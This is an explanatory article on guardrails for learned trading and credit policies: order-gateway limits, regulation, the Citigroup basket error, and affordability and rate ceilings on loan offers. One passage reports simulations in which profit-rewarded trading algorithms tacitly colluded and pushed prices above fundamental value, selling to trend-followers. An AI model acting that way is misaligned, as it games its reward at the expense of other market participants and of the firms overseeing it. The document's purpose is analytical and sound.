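# Guardrails for learned trading and lending policies: hard limits, shadow deployment, kill switches and exploration budgets

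## Learned policies in trading and lending

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Banks, brokers and trading firms have long written such rules by hand, such as selling if the price falls below a set level or declining anyone with a recent bankruptcy. A computer fits a learned policy from past data or by trial and error, and often nobody can state in a sentence what the policy will do in a given case. Firms use learned policies to split large share orders into smaller ones and to decide who gets a loan. They add guardrails because such a policy can act thousands of times before anyone looks at a single decision.

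### One order and one loan

If a pension fund asks a broker to buy 60,000 shares by the end of the day, buying them all at once would push up the price the fund pays. RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research team, therefore treats such an order as a series of decisions about how many shares to buy at each step.

The *state* is what the policy observes before acting: the shares still to buy, the minutes left, recent prices, and perhaps a forecast of the next few minutes. The *action* is the number of shares to send now or, in some of the designs described in *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026), a percentage of the market's trading volume. The *reward* is the action's score, for example how far the purchase price was below or above the price when the order arrived.

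Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026), an account of a research project at that trading firm, describes a very short hand-written policy for this problem. If the short-term forecast favours trading now, the policy trades the number of remaining shares divided by the remaining time. With 6,000 shares and 60 minutes left, it trades 100 shares this minute. If the required pace has risen above a threshold that depends on the share's volatility, the policy trades all the remaining shares because time is running out. Otherwise it does nothing. A learned policy replaces these rules with a function that training has adjusted until its rewards are high.

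In lending, the state includes the applicant's income, debts and payment record, and the lender's own cost of funds. The action is the decision whether to approve the loan, at what interest rate, and up to what limit. The reward is the interest and fees the lender collects, minus the cost of funds and whatever the borrower fails to repay.

Researchers usually write both problems as a Markov decision process. *From Rules to Rewards* (2025), a paper on setting interest rates by machine, defines this as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, P gives the probability of each next state after an action, and R is the reward. The discount factor γ, normally between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where E is the average over all possible outcomes,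 weighted by their probability.

*Exploration* means choosing an action that does not look best now in order to learn its result. Without it, a system would always take the action with the best estimate so far and learn little about the others. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a common method, Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table with an expected payoff for every pair of state and action. After each action, it moves the entry part of the way towards the observed result. One setting, the weight given to new experience, determines how far the entry moves. If the table puts the cost of an action at 5 cents a share, the real cost is 9 cents and the weight is one tenth, the entry becomes 5.4 cents (ignoring any effect on later steps). A second setting determines how often the program explores, and designers generally lower that rate as the estimates improve.

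### From a score to an agent

The simplest learned policy is a prediction with a cut-off. A model estimates the probability p that an applicant will default, and the lender approves everyone whose p is below the cut-off. For a one-year loan at interest rate r, with a cost of funds c and a loss of a fraction d of the principal after a default, the expected profit per dollar lent is (1 − p)r − pd − c. This is positive when p is below (r − c)/(r + d), which gives the cut-off. At 12% interest, a 4% cost of funds and a 60% loss, the lender should approve applicants with a default probability of up to about 11%. The model learns only p, and the rest of the policy is a rule that a person chose and can read.

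Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind Goldstein's table, learns directly which action to take. It suits problems in which one decision affects the next, as when buying 5,000 shares now moves the price of the remaining 55,000. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, describes this as a change from prediction to policy in its summary of a guide by Igor Halperin, Petter Kolm and Gordon Ritter. A firm can train such a policy on historical data or in a simulator, then freeze it and deploy it.

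A firm can also let the policy keep learning from its own results after deployment. The version running in June is then slightly different from the one the firm tested in March, and an approval based on the March test becomes less reliable as the policy changes.

A trading agent built on a language model reads news, company filings and prices, writes out its reasoning, and calls other software to place an order. Its builders may never have trained it on trading results, in which case its policy comes from general training on text and the instructions they wrote. That makes it quick to build but hard to describe as a function of a known list of inputs.

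### What firms actually run

Lenders commonly use prediction models. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, of whom 299 said their banks used AI in credit and risk decisions. Two software vendors, SAS and Microsoft, took part in that research, which counted everything from older statistical learning to chatbots as AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of the financial firms it surveyed had AI credit-risk modelling at the pilot stage or beyond. More than half of the surveyed firms were fintechs, some of which presumably do not lend.

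Reinforcement learning is in use, but narrowly and mostly in trading. The Royal Bank of Canada's Aiden platform, which dates from 2020 according to Verdict, uses it to execute client orders, and Nasdaq uses it in an order type called Dynamic M-ELO. In lending, most published work is research. *From Rules to Rewards* is about decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain run the loan pools, and a study at Advanzia Bank, a Luxembourg card issuer, is about credit limits. Firms in the Cambridge survey reported using generative and agentic AI more widely than reinforcement learning. The Cambridge researchers think this may be because packaged products are easier to adopt.

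Much of the trading research is also done only in simulators. For example, the learned policies in Hudson River Trading's project made more money than the three-line rule in a simulator built from historical data. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* criticizes many studies in the field for using oversimplified price movements or ignoring the effect of the policy's own orders on the price.

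It is hard to establish how many policies keep learning while in use. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which market participants rely on which algorithms. In the SAS and Microsoft survey, 36% of banks said they continuously retrain or update their models, but that could include refitting a credit score each month on newly repaid loans, which does not involve experimenting on customers. There is some sign of continual adaptation outside the large firms. In the Atlanta Fed conference panel *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky described people on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket using adaptive models to generate new trading models in real time.

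Language-model trading agents have been studied extensively but so far have little authority. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies, of which 80 tested a system by having it choose trades and tracking the results in a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or a live market. Only 47 of the 80 reported explicit transaction costs, so it is difficult to tell whether the profits in the other 33 would remain after fees.

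The best evidence on practice comes from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that, of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 2% (about two firms) had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes within a year. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that these results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that the sample is also lopsided, with ten respondents accounting for 43% of all the AI systems reported.

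JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article. In Hong Kong, the securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their local affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！* reports that 30% of respondents used agentic AI, in some cases for trading-related work. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly limit autonomous AI to lower-risk operational tasks, though Euronext also reports a warning that this could change quickly.

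This is consistent with the existence of Aiden. An execution policy chooses the size and timing of small orders after someone else has decided what to buy, so a manager who says AI does not decide trades may not be counting execution policies. The survey figures for "agents" therefore probably understate how much learned software is already used on live orders.

### Why a good average does not bound the worst case

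Training maximises an average, which can be positive even if the policy has an occasional ruinous day. For example, a policy that earns $1,000 on 9,999 days out of 10,000 and loses $5 million on the other makes an average of about $500 a day. If bad days occur at random, a 1,000-day test has roughly a 90% chance of including none of them, and would then show a profit of $1,000 every day.

Rare market states are an obvious risk for learned trading policies, because the training data contain few examples of them. Kedrosky's group tested language models on seven thinly disguised financial crises, from the Great Depression to the interest-rate scares since 2022. The models tended to respond calmly to the crises and overreact to trivial cases. Kedrosky attributes this to the training text, since people also predict worst at turning points. These are early results from a conference talk, but they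 concern the moments when a trading policy can lose most. Trading policies can also cause these rare states. In another of the group's simulations, adaptive AI traders with about 6% of the market were enough to cause synchronised movement and repeated crises.

A policy may also misbehave because its reward encourages the wrong behavior. In a mild case at Hudson River Trading, one of the better policies tended to finish the day with part of the order unfilled, and the proposed fix was to adjust the reward. Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji found a more serious case in simulations where several learning algorithms traded on private information, each rewarded for its own profit. Without communicating, the algorithms settled on trading less aggressively than they would have if competing, which raised their joint profits. More sophisticated versions, which could plan ahead, pushed prices above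 fundamental value and sold to trend-followers on the way down, a form of manipulation that a reward based only on profit does not penalize.

Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a human subject, does not behave differently in a laboratory. But the artificial market may still differ from a real one, and the collusion depended on how much random trading the market had. It appeared when there was little or a lot, but not in between.

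Market and credit conditions change after a policy is trained. A simulated trading model that the CFA Institute published in 2026 followed nine market factors and traded one instrument once a day. Its developers warned that live trading would add fees, borrowing constraints, delays and market conditions unlike the training data. Lenders also meet conditions unlike their training data when unemployment rises or a new kind of customer starts to apply. Yet only 19% of the banks in the SAS and Microsoft survey monitored in real time for drift, meaning a growing mismatch between a model and current data.

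Software faults can cause losses even when the policy itself is sound. In 2012, a botched software release cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Shared suppliers increase the risk because one faulty update can reach many firms at once. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the British survey rated highly material.

One reply is to put risk into the reward. The CFA Institute's summary recommends

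Reward = Profit − Costs − λ × Risk,

where λ sets how heavily risk counts and the risk term may be the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. This is worth doing, and it steers training away from the policy in the $5 million example, provided the data contain the bad day. It still sets no ceiling. A large enough expected profit can outweigh the penalty, and a coding error downstream of the policy never enters the formula. The same summary accordingly asks for hard limits on exposure, turnover and market participation as well, both in training and in live use.

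### Feedback in seconds and feedback in months

Feedback on an execution policy arrives almost at once. Within seconds of an order for 100 shares, the broker can compare the price paid with the price quoted. The CFA Institute's summary suggests starting with order execution partly for this reason. However, Hudson River Trading found the rewards so noisy that one learning method fitted the noise, and small changes in the state then produced large jumps in the action. Some trading decisions also take longer to evaluate, and it may be months before a firm can tell whether a hedge worked. But losses can arrive as fast as orders, and Knight had less than an hour to stop them.

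A lender can take months to find out that its lending policy is faulty. Lenders commonly count a borrower as in default once a payment is 90 days late. If the first payment is due after a month, even a borrower who never pays anything takes about four months to appear in the figures, and most defaults come later. A lender making 1,000 loans a month with a faulty policy will have made about 4,000 before the first default appears in the data. No single loan is likely to do much damage, but the lender cannot cancel the ones it has already paid out.

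The feedback is also incomplete. If 10,000 people apply for a loan and the lender approves 6,000, it learns which of the 6,000 repay but not whether the other 4,000 would have. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, in which the policy's own decisions determine which outcomes are observed. If a model underestimates the risk of lending to self-employed applicants, their defaults will eventually correct it. But if it overestimates the risk, the lender declines them and never sees the repayments that would reveal the error, so the mistake can persist for years. Trading has a weaker form of the problem, because a firm that doesn't send an order can still see where the price went, but not how the market would have reacted to the order.

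Exploration is the direct remedy, but it is more expensive for a lender than for a broker. A broker can try a slightly larger order and lose a fraction of a cent per share. To learn whether applicants below its cut-off would repay, a lender has to lend money to some of them.

### Where the guardrails sit

A learned policy turns live inputs into a proposed action, which then goes to the market or the customer. The four guardrails act at different points in this process.

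- An *exploration budget* governs the choice of action, by putting an approved ceiling on the loss or exposure that experiments may incur over a stated period.
- A *hard limit* stands between the proposed action and the outside world, where it blocks or changes any order or loan that breaks a fixed rule, and neither the policy nor the desk using it can lift it.
- *Shadow deployment* cuts the path just after the policy, which receives live inputs and has its decisions recorded while the existing, trusted way of deciding (the baseline policy) still deals with the market or the customer.
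- A *kill switch* works from outside the path, stopping the policy at once and cancelling or freezing what it has in progress, such as unfilled orders or credit that a borrower has not yet drawn.

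## Hard limits on trading orders

A trading firm applies its hard limits in a gateway, a program through which it sends all its orders. For each order, the gateway looks up a reference price, the firm's current holding and its orders already waiting at the exchange. It compares the new order with fixed limits, then forwards or rejects it, though some gateways instead shrink an order until it fits. The checks are the same whether the order came from a neural network, a simple rule or a person, so whoever writes them does not need to know how the policy reached its decision.

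*Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, applies the American rule in this way to every order, manual or automatic, including the quotes of market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell.

### What the gateway checks

A *price collar* is the range around a reference price outside which a firm blocks its own orders. The reference is often the mid price, halfway between the highest price a buyer is bidding and the lowest price a seller is asking. If a corrupted input or a strange forecast leads a policy to bid 80 for a share that trades at 50, the collar blocks the order. A collar needs a reliable reference price. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, lists it as good practice to have a substitute ready, such as the last sale price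 or the previous day's closing price. If no reference is available, the safe default is to reject the order.

The *maximum order volume* limits the number of shares in one order, and the *maximum order value* limits the price multiplied by that number. A firm needs both. A volume limit treats an order for 100,000 shares the same whether it is worth $50,000, at 50 cents a share, or $50 million, at $500 a share. But the volume limit still works when the price data are wrong. Some firms also compare an order with the share's average daily volume, because an order that is trivial for a heavily traded share can overwhelm the market for a thinly traded one.

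Many small orders can pass these checks and still add up to a dangerous holding. A *position cap* therefore limits the total holding or exposure a policy may build up. The gateway must count waiting orders as well as shares already held, because those orders may fill at any moment.

A *message limit* restricts how many instructions to place, change or cancel orders a firm can send in a given period. A policy that revises its order every time the price changes can flood an exchange with messages without trading any shares. FINRA found that some firms ran separate controls on separate connections and failed to assess a customer's messages across all of them. Cancellations also count as messages, so it makes sense to reserve some capacity for them. Otherwise, a policy that has used up its allowance could leave orders in the market that the firm can no longer cancel.

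A *repeated-execution throttle* counts how many times a strategy has run. After a set number of runs, it switches the trading system off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

### Three bids for one share

Suppose the mid price is 50.00 and the firm has set a collar of 1%, a position cap of 100,000 shares and a maximum order value of $1.5 million. It holds 60,000 shares and has buy orders for another 15,000 waiting at the exchange. The collar runs from 49.50 to 50.50, and the room left under the cap is 100,000 − 60,000 − 15,000 = 25,000 shares.

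The policy first bids 50.60, which is above 50.50, so the order fails the collar whatever its size. The policy then bids for 40,000 shares at 50.40. This price is acceptable, but the order fails both the cap and the value limit because the holding could reach 115,000 shares and the order is worth $2.016 million. A bid for 25,000 shares at 50.40 passes. It is worth $1.26 million and would bring the holding to exactly 100,000 if every waiting order filled.

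A gateway that ignored waiting orders would have calculated room for 40,000 shares. The policy could have bought them in two orders of 20,000, and the firm might have ended up with 115,000. Waiting sell orders should not free up room for more buying, because they may never fill.

The collar, the value limit and the cap together would still let the policy repeatedly buy 25,000 shares at 50.50 and sell them at 49.50. If the mid price stayed at 50.00, every order would pass, and each round trip would lose $25,000. A throttle set at 20 executions would stop the policy after ten round trips and a loss of $250,000.

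### When the price alone breaches a cap

Firms often express position caps in money, so a price move can breach a cap even when the firm places no order. Suppose the same firm also caps its exposure to this share at $3.1 million. Its 60,000 shares are worth $3 million at $50.00 but $3.12 million at $52.00.

While the firm is over the cap, the gateway should allow only trades that reduce its exposure. Rejecting every order would also block the sales that would bring the exposure down. In this case, the gateway would block new purchases, and the firm would cancel the buy orders still waiting. The policy could sell, but only up to the current holding minus any sales already waiting. With a holding of 60,000 shares and sell orders for 10,000 in the market, it could offer at most 50,000 more. Without that limit, a sale of 150,000 shares might count as "reducing" the holding and leave the firm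 owing 90,000 shares it doesn't have.

The gateway doesn't have to force an immediate sale. The excess in this example is only $20,000, or about 385 shares, and if every firm had to trade as soon as it crossed its cap, those trades could push prices further in the same direction. The risk managers decide how fast to reduce the position.

### Parent orders and child orders

An execution policy splits a large order (the *parent order*) into small ones (*child orders*). If a firm checks only the child orders, it can miss a mistake in the parent order. Suppose the pension fund's order for 60,000 shares reaches the broker as 6 million. The policy splits it into 60,000 child orders of 100 shares. At about $50 a share, each child order is worth about $5,000, far below any sensible value limit.

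The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) covers this case in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It expects firms to apply volume or value limits to the parent order and to each child order, and to check the running total of child orders so that an algorithm caught in a loop cannot trade more than the parent order specified. If a software fault stops the policy from recording its purchases, the policy may keep ordering as if it still had 60,000 shares left to buy, but the check on the running total would stop it at 60,000.

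Prices need a similar cumulative check. Each child order can stay within 1% of the current mid price while the purchases push that price up. Ten purchases that each raise it by 0.3% raise it by about 3% in total, and none of them breaches the 1% collar. FINRA suggests comparing later child orders with the market price at the time of the first one.

### Exchange price bands and trading halts

Exchanges also set price bands, which prevent all participants from trading at extreme prices, whereas a firm's collar blocks that firm's mistakes before they reach the market.

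In the United States, the LULD Plan (for "limit up, limit down") sets the bands by the formula

Price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage).

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For shares in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000 that closed above $3 the day before, the band is 5% for most of the day and doubles in the last 25 minutes. Most other shares above $3 have a 10% band. If the best offer falls to the lower band, or the best bid rises to the upper one, all the orders quoted at that price must be executed or cancelled within 15 seconds. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it may extend by another five.

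With a reference price of 50.00, the 5% band runs from 47.50 to 52.50, so the exchange would have accepted the bid at 50.60 in the earlier example. The band moves with the five-minute average, so a policy that pushes the price up slowly may never reach its upper limit. The exchange also cannot tell whether an order is too large for the firm's capital.

EU law leaves exchanges to set the percentages. Article 48 of MiFID II requires them to reject orders beyond preset price and volume thresholds and to be able to halt or constrain trading after a large price move. ESMA nevertheless tells firms not to rely solely on these controls, and FINRA has criticised American brokers for letting exchanges set their financial thresholds for them.

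### What the law requires

Article 15 of RTS 6, the EU's regulation on algorithmic trading, requires price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes, message limits and repeated-execution throttles. The collars must apply both to each order and over a period of time, and the firm must immediately include every order it sends when calculating its limits.

Article 15 requires market and credit risk limits based on factors including the firm's capital and risk tolerance, but it does not mention position caps by name. Article 8 requires firms to set a limit on a strategy's positions before an algorithm goes live. Both articles also apply in Britain, where they appear in the FCA Handbook's *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017).

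The American equivalent is SEC Rule 15c3-5, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011). It covers brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, and describes results more than mechanisms. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that

- would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital threshold,
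- exceed appropriate limits on price or size, singly or over a short period, or
- appear to be duplicates.

The rule does not separately require a throttle or a message limit, although SEC staff expect market makers' controls to prevent excessive quoting. It is distinctive in making the broker responsible for the controls. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits, so a hedge fund whose policy trades through the broker's connection cannot change them. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

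Neither law sets a percentage or dollar amount. SEC staff leave the threshold to the broker's business judgment but expect the broker to be able to show why it chose that threshold and how the threshold limits potential losses.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA's briefing gives the clearest account of who may change a limit, though it is not binding. It calls hard limits on orders *hard blocks* and soft limits *soft blocks*. A soft block is a threshold that triggers a warning, which an authorised person may dismiss. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends adding soft blocks at lower thresholds.

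Under the briefing, a trader may not lift a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the limit has first been thoroughly reviewed. Any change to a hard limit should involve the risk management and compliance departments. Traders should be unable to get around the limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. ESMA wants firms to write the limits into the algorithm's code where possible.

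Article 15 has a procedure for making an exception when the firm still wants to send a blocked order. The exception must be temporary, concern one specific trade and arise from exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it, so the desk cannot approve its own request.

Soft blocks are less useful for a policy that trades without a person at the desk. ESMA recommends that traders have to take a deliberate step to dismiss a warning, such as retyping the order, but a policy that sends thousands of orders an hour has nobody to do that. The firm can hold each flagged order until someone reviews it, which may be too late for the trade, or it can let the order go and alert the monitoring staff, in which case only the hard limit can stop an order.

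### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

ESMA's guidance on these controls grew out of a review that followed the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. This was evidently the crash of 2 May 2022, when Citigroup's London trading company sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake.

According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares as a hedge typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 orders totaling $444 billion.

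The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. The price feed behind it was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see.

A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of British banks, attributes 65 of them to hard limits and the rest to soft ones. Most of the soft warnings were for orders above $50 million or above 30% of a share's average daily volume. The whole basket also had a soft limit of $100 million, but its warning showed only that the value could not be found for lack of market data. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings together without scrolling. A last confirmation box showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the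 trader clicked "OK".

The FCA traced what happened to the 349 orders:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits blocked them at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| They began to trade, and later controls suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| They remained free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

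The algorithm that received the orders was designed to spread them over the day and worked as intended. Most of the later suspensions apparently came from a limit on the rate of messages, since the Prudential Regulation Authority counted 234 alerts of that kind. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after they started trading. By then an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total. According to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers, this was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

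The most important missing control was a hard limit on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had not extended it to London. The FCA concluded that this limit would have stopped every order. A hard limit of 95% of average daily volume would also have stopped them, but the bank applied it to orders sent directly to the market and not to orders sent through its algorithms.

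The hard limit of $2 billion on each order was very loose. It was about 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket, which would have been about $166,000. The bank later reduced this limit to $250 million and added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London.

Even these new limits allow a large mistake. If a trader entered the same basket at 60 times its intended size, it would be worth about $3.5 billion, with an average order of $10 million. The basket would pass both value limits, although it would be more than twice what Citigroup sold that morning. The volume limit might catch some of the orders, but stopping the rest would again depend on a trader reading the soft warning.

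No learned policy was involved in the error, but one that submitted the same basket would have been subject to the same limits. Without a trader to check the firm's exposure, the selling might have gone on longer.

### How tight the limits should be

ESMA expects firms to calibrate their limits with quantitative data and to document the reasoning. Trading, risk management and compliance staff should all take part. The limits should reflect the type of trading, the instrument, the exchange, the firm's risk tolerance, and current prices, volatility and liquidity.

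As a simple starting point, a firm might use its past legitimate orders, setting the soft limit near the largest in a normal month and the hard limit somewhat above the largest on record. However, a learned policy's orders from last year show only how it behaved under that year's conditions.

ESMA asks firms to consider all the trading signals their systems may act on, including those from technologies that may give different outputs for the same input. Its briefing names reinforcement learning, deep learning and generative AI. In the arrangement it describes, one of these systems produces a signal and a conventional algorithm turns it into orders, often with no human intervention.

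The briefing does not prescribe a test for such signals, but a firm can feed the order system artificial ones, including the largest that the policy's output format allows, and see which of the resulting orders pass the gateway. This does not require predicting when the policy would produce such a signal. The firm would need to repeat the test if retraining changed the range of possible outputs.

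Limits that are too tight also cost money. Suppose the best bid in a volatile market is 49.30 and the best offer is 50.70. The mid price is still 50.00 and a 1% collar still runs from 49.50 to 50.50, so the firm can no longer buy at the offer or sell at the bid, even if it urgently needs to reduce a position.

An earlier case at Citigroup shows how rejecting legitimate orders can lead to losses. In May 2018, a client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, which would have left the bank with no net position. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff split the purchase in two and managed to send an order for 2 million shares, with no price limit, before the closing auction ended. They did not see the rejected sale until afterwards. The purchase pushed up the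 closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit was not unreasonable, but the bank's system did not check orders against it in advance or show staff that the two orders belonged together.

Firms often widen a limit that blocks trades and then forget to narrow it again. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15%. The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On the day of the basket error, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that a 5% setting would have reduced the amount sold.

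In another part of the bank, traders changed a maximum-value limit 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval the bank's policy required. FINRA recommends that firms document approval for each temporary increase and have a process, which they can automate, for restoring the original limit.

Limits that adjust to market conditions can reduce the need for manual changes, and ESMA considers it good practice to update them during the day where feasible. But if a collar widens automatically with volatility, a policy that is causing the volatility will get more room to trade. A fixed outer limit avoids this, provided only people outside the trading desk can change it.

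There is a strong case for fairly tight hard limits on a learned policy's orders when they would add to a position. The firm can review a blocked purchase and send it a few minutes later, usually at a modest cost, but it cannot recall a completed one. The collar should be wider for orders that reduce a position, because blocking them keeps the firm exposed. Tight limits also require staff who can decide on exceptions quickly, or the desk will press for permanently looser limits.

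ESMA also asks firms to record how often each limit blocks an order. These records help identify limits that are too tight, especially if someone reviews the blocked orders and marks which were mistakes. They are less helpful for finding loose limits, because a limit that has blocked nothing for a year may be well placed or thousands of times too high. To find loose limits, a firm has to send deliberately wrong orders, such as FINRA's example of a very large order in a thinly traded share, through a test version of the gateway.

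## Hard rules on credit decisions

A lender can put a gateway between its policy and its customers, much as a trading firm puts one between its policy and the exchange. The lender has more time for each check, because an applicant can wait a minute for an answer. Many of the lender's rules come from consumer law and protect the borrower as well as the firm.

### The path of an application

Lenders can run the rules that need only the applicant's details before the model, and the rules that depend on the offer after it.

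*Eligibility rules* come first. The applicant must be an adult, live where the lender may lend, and perhaps have no recent bankruptcy. *Fraud rules*, which check for stolen identities and altered documents, also belong before the model, because a forged payslip would give it a false income. The lender should normally put an application with a suspicious document on hold until an investigator has looked at the document.

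The model then scores the remaining applicants. The *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), developed by the American nonprofit FinRegLab with a group of banks, gives the example of a lender that approves everyone with a credit score of 700 or more, rejects everyone below 600, and looks more closely at those in between. A learned policy may also propose a loan amount and an interest rate.

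Four ceilings apply to that proposal:

- The *affordability test* limits the loan to what the applicant can repay out of income, after living costs and existing debts.
- The *rate cap* is the highest interest rate the law allows.
- The *maximum loan* is the largest amount the lender offers to anyone on that product.
- A *portfolio cap* limits total lending to one segment, such as people who have recently become self-employed.

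A rule that refuses the applicant outright beats all the others. Otherwise the strictest ceiling wins:

Amount = the smallest of (policy's amount, affordable amount, maximum loan, room under the portfolio cap)

Rate = the lower of (policy's rate, rate cap)

Sometimes no offer satisfies every rule. If the lender's smallest loan is $2,000 and the applicant can afford only $1,500, the lender should refuse rather than round up. If its pricing rules require an interest rate of at least 38% for an applicant this risky and the legal maximum is 36%, it cannot make the loan.

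The portfolio cap should be checked last because it depends on the final loan amount. Suppose a lender has a $20 million cap on a segment, has already lent $19.6 million, and is waiting for answers to $300,000 of offers. Counting those offers in full, it has $100,000 left. Open offers are like a trading firm's unfilled orders, except that the lender has days to react as applicants accept them. It could reasonably count only part of the $300,000, provided it stops making offers in time if unusually many applicants accept.

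### An offer of $8,000 at 39%

Suppose an applicant asks for $8,000 and the policy offers the full amount at 39% interest. For simplicity, assume the borrower repays the loan and interest together after a year. The maximum loan is $10,000 and the segment has $100,000 left under its limit, so the loan is within both.

The lender should apply the 36% rate cap before the affordability test, because the rate affects how much the applicant can afford to borrow. The applicant has $850 a month left after tax, living costs and existing debts. The lender's rule allows repayments to take two thirds of that, or $6,800 over the year. At 36%, a $5,000 loan costs exactly $6,800 to repay. At 39%, the most the applicant could borrow under the same rule would be $4,892.

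The gateway therefore overrides both parts of the proposal and changes the offer to $5,000 at 36%. If the lender charges fees, it may have to count them towards the cap. Deducting a $150 fee from this loan would leave the borrower with $4,850 and the same $6,800 to repay, an effective rate of about 40%.

The policy judged the original offer profitable, but that says little about the new one. Suppose the applicant has a 25% chance of default, the lender loses 60% of the principal after a default, and funds cost 4%. The formula (1 − p)r − pd − c then gives an expected profit of 10.25 cents per dollar at 39% and 8 cents at 36%. If it also costs $450 to find the customer, process the application and collect the payments, the results are:

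| Offer | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| $8,000 at 39% | $370 |
| $8,000 at 36% | $190 |
| $5,000 at 39% | $63 |
| $5,000 at 36% | −$50 |

Either change alone would leave the lender with a profit, but the two together produce a loss. The lender therefore has to check that the final offer is profitable after applying all the ceilings. At 36% it would need to lend at least $5,625 to cover the $450, which is more than the applicant can afford. The profit test must not be able to raise the amount again, so the lender refuses the application.

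Before doing so, it should also rerun the default model on the new terms. A smaller loan is easier to repay, and if the chance of default falls from 25% to 23%, the expected loss of $50 becomes an expected profit of $46.

The example also shows why a lender needs an affordability test. The policy calculated an expected profit of $370 on a loan with a one in four chance of default. Interest from borrowers who repay covers the lender's losses on those who default, but it doesn't help the defaulting borrowers.

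### Restricting a credit-limit policy

A credit card issuer can change a customer's limit repeatedly. One way to control a learned policy that makes these changes is to give it very few choices. *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning* (Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues, 2023) did this with data from Rappi, a Latin American delivery app that also issues a credit card.

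Their policy could either keep a customer's limit or raise it by a fixed percentage that the company chose. It applied only to customers who were up to date with their payments and had held the card for at least three months. The researchers allowed only one size of increase because almost all past increases in the data were that size. They also left out reductions, which they thought carried a high risk to the company's reputation.

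These restrictions limit the possible damage before training begins. If the fixed increase were 20%, even the worst policy could raise total credit limits by no more than 20% in one review. But the researchers proposed a review every three months, and four 20% increases would slightly more than double a customer's limit in a year. A lender would therefore also need to cap each customer's limit or the number of increases per year.

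The researchers did not set a portfolio cap. Instead, the policy could observe how far its earlier decisions had raised the company's *provisions*, the money a lender sets aside for expected losses. For each customer, the provision is

PD × LGD × [balance + CCF × (limit − balance)],

where PD is the probability of default, LGD is the share of the debt the lender would lose, and CCF is the share of the unused limit that a customer is likely to draw before defaulting. The part in square brackets is also a sensible measure of exposure for a portfolio cap on credit cards. Exposure can then rise without any new lending decision, if customers under financial pressure begin to draw on their unused limits.

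The trained policy raised the credit limits of 19% of customers. It became more selective once provisions had risen by 14% of the amount that raising every eligible customer's limit would have added, and the final rise was 46% of that amount. A hard cap would have fixed the final rise in advance.

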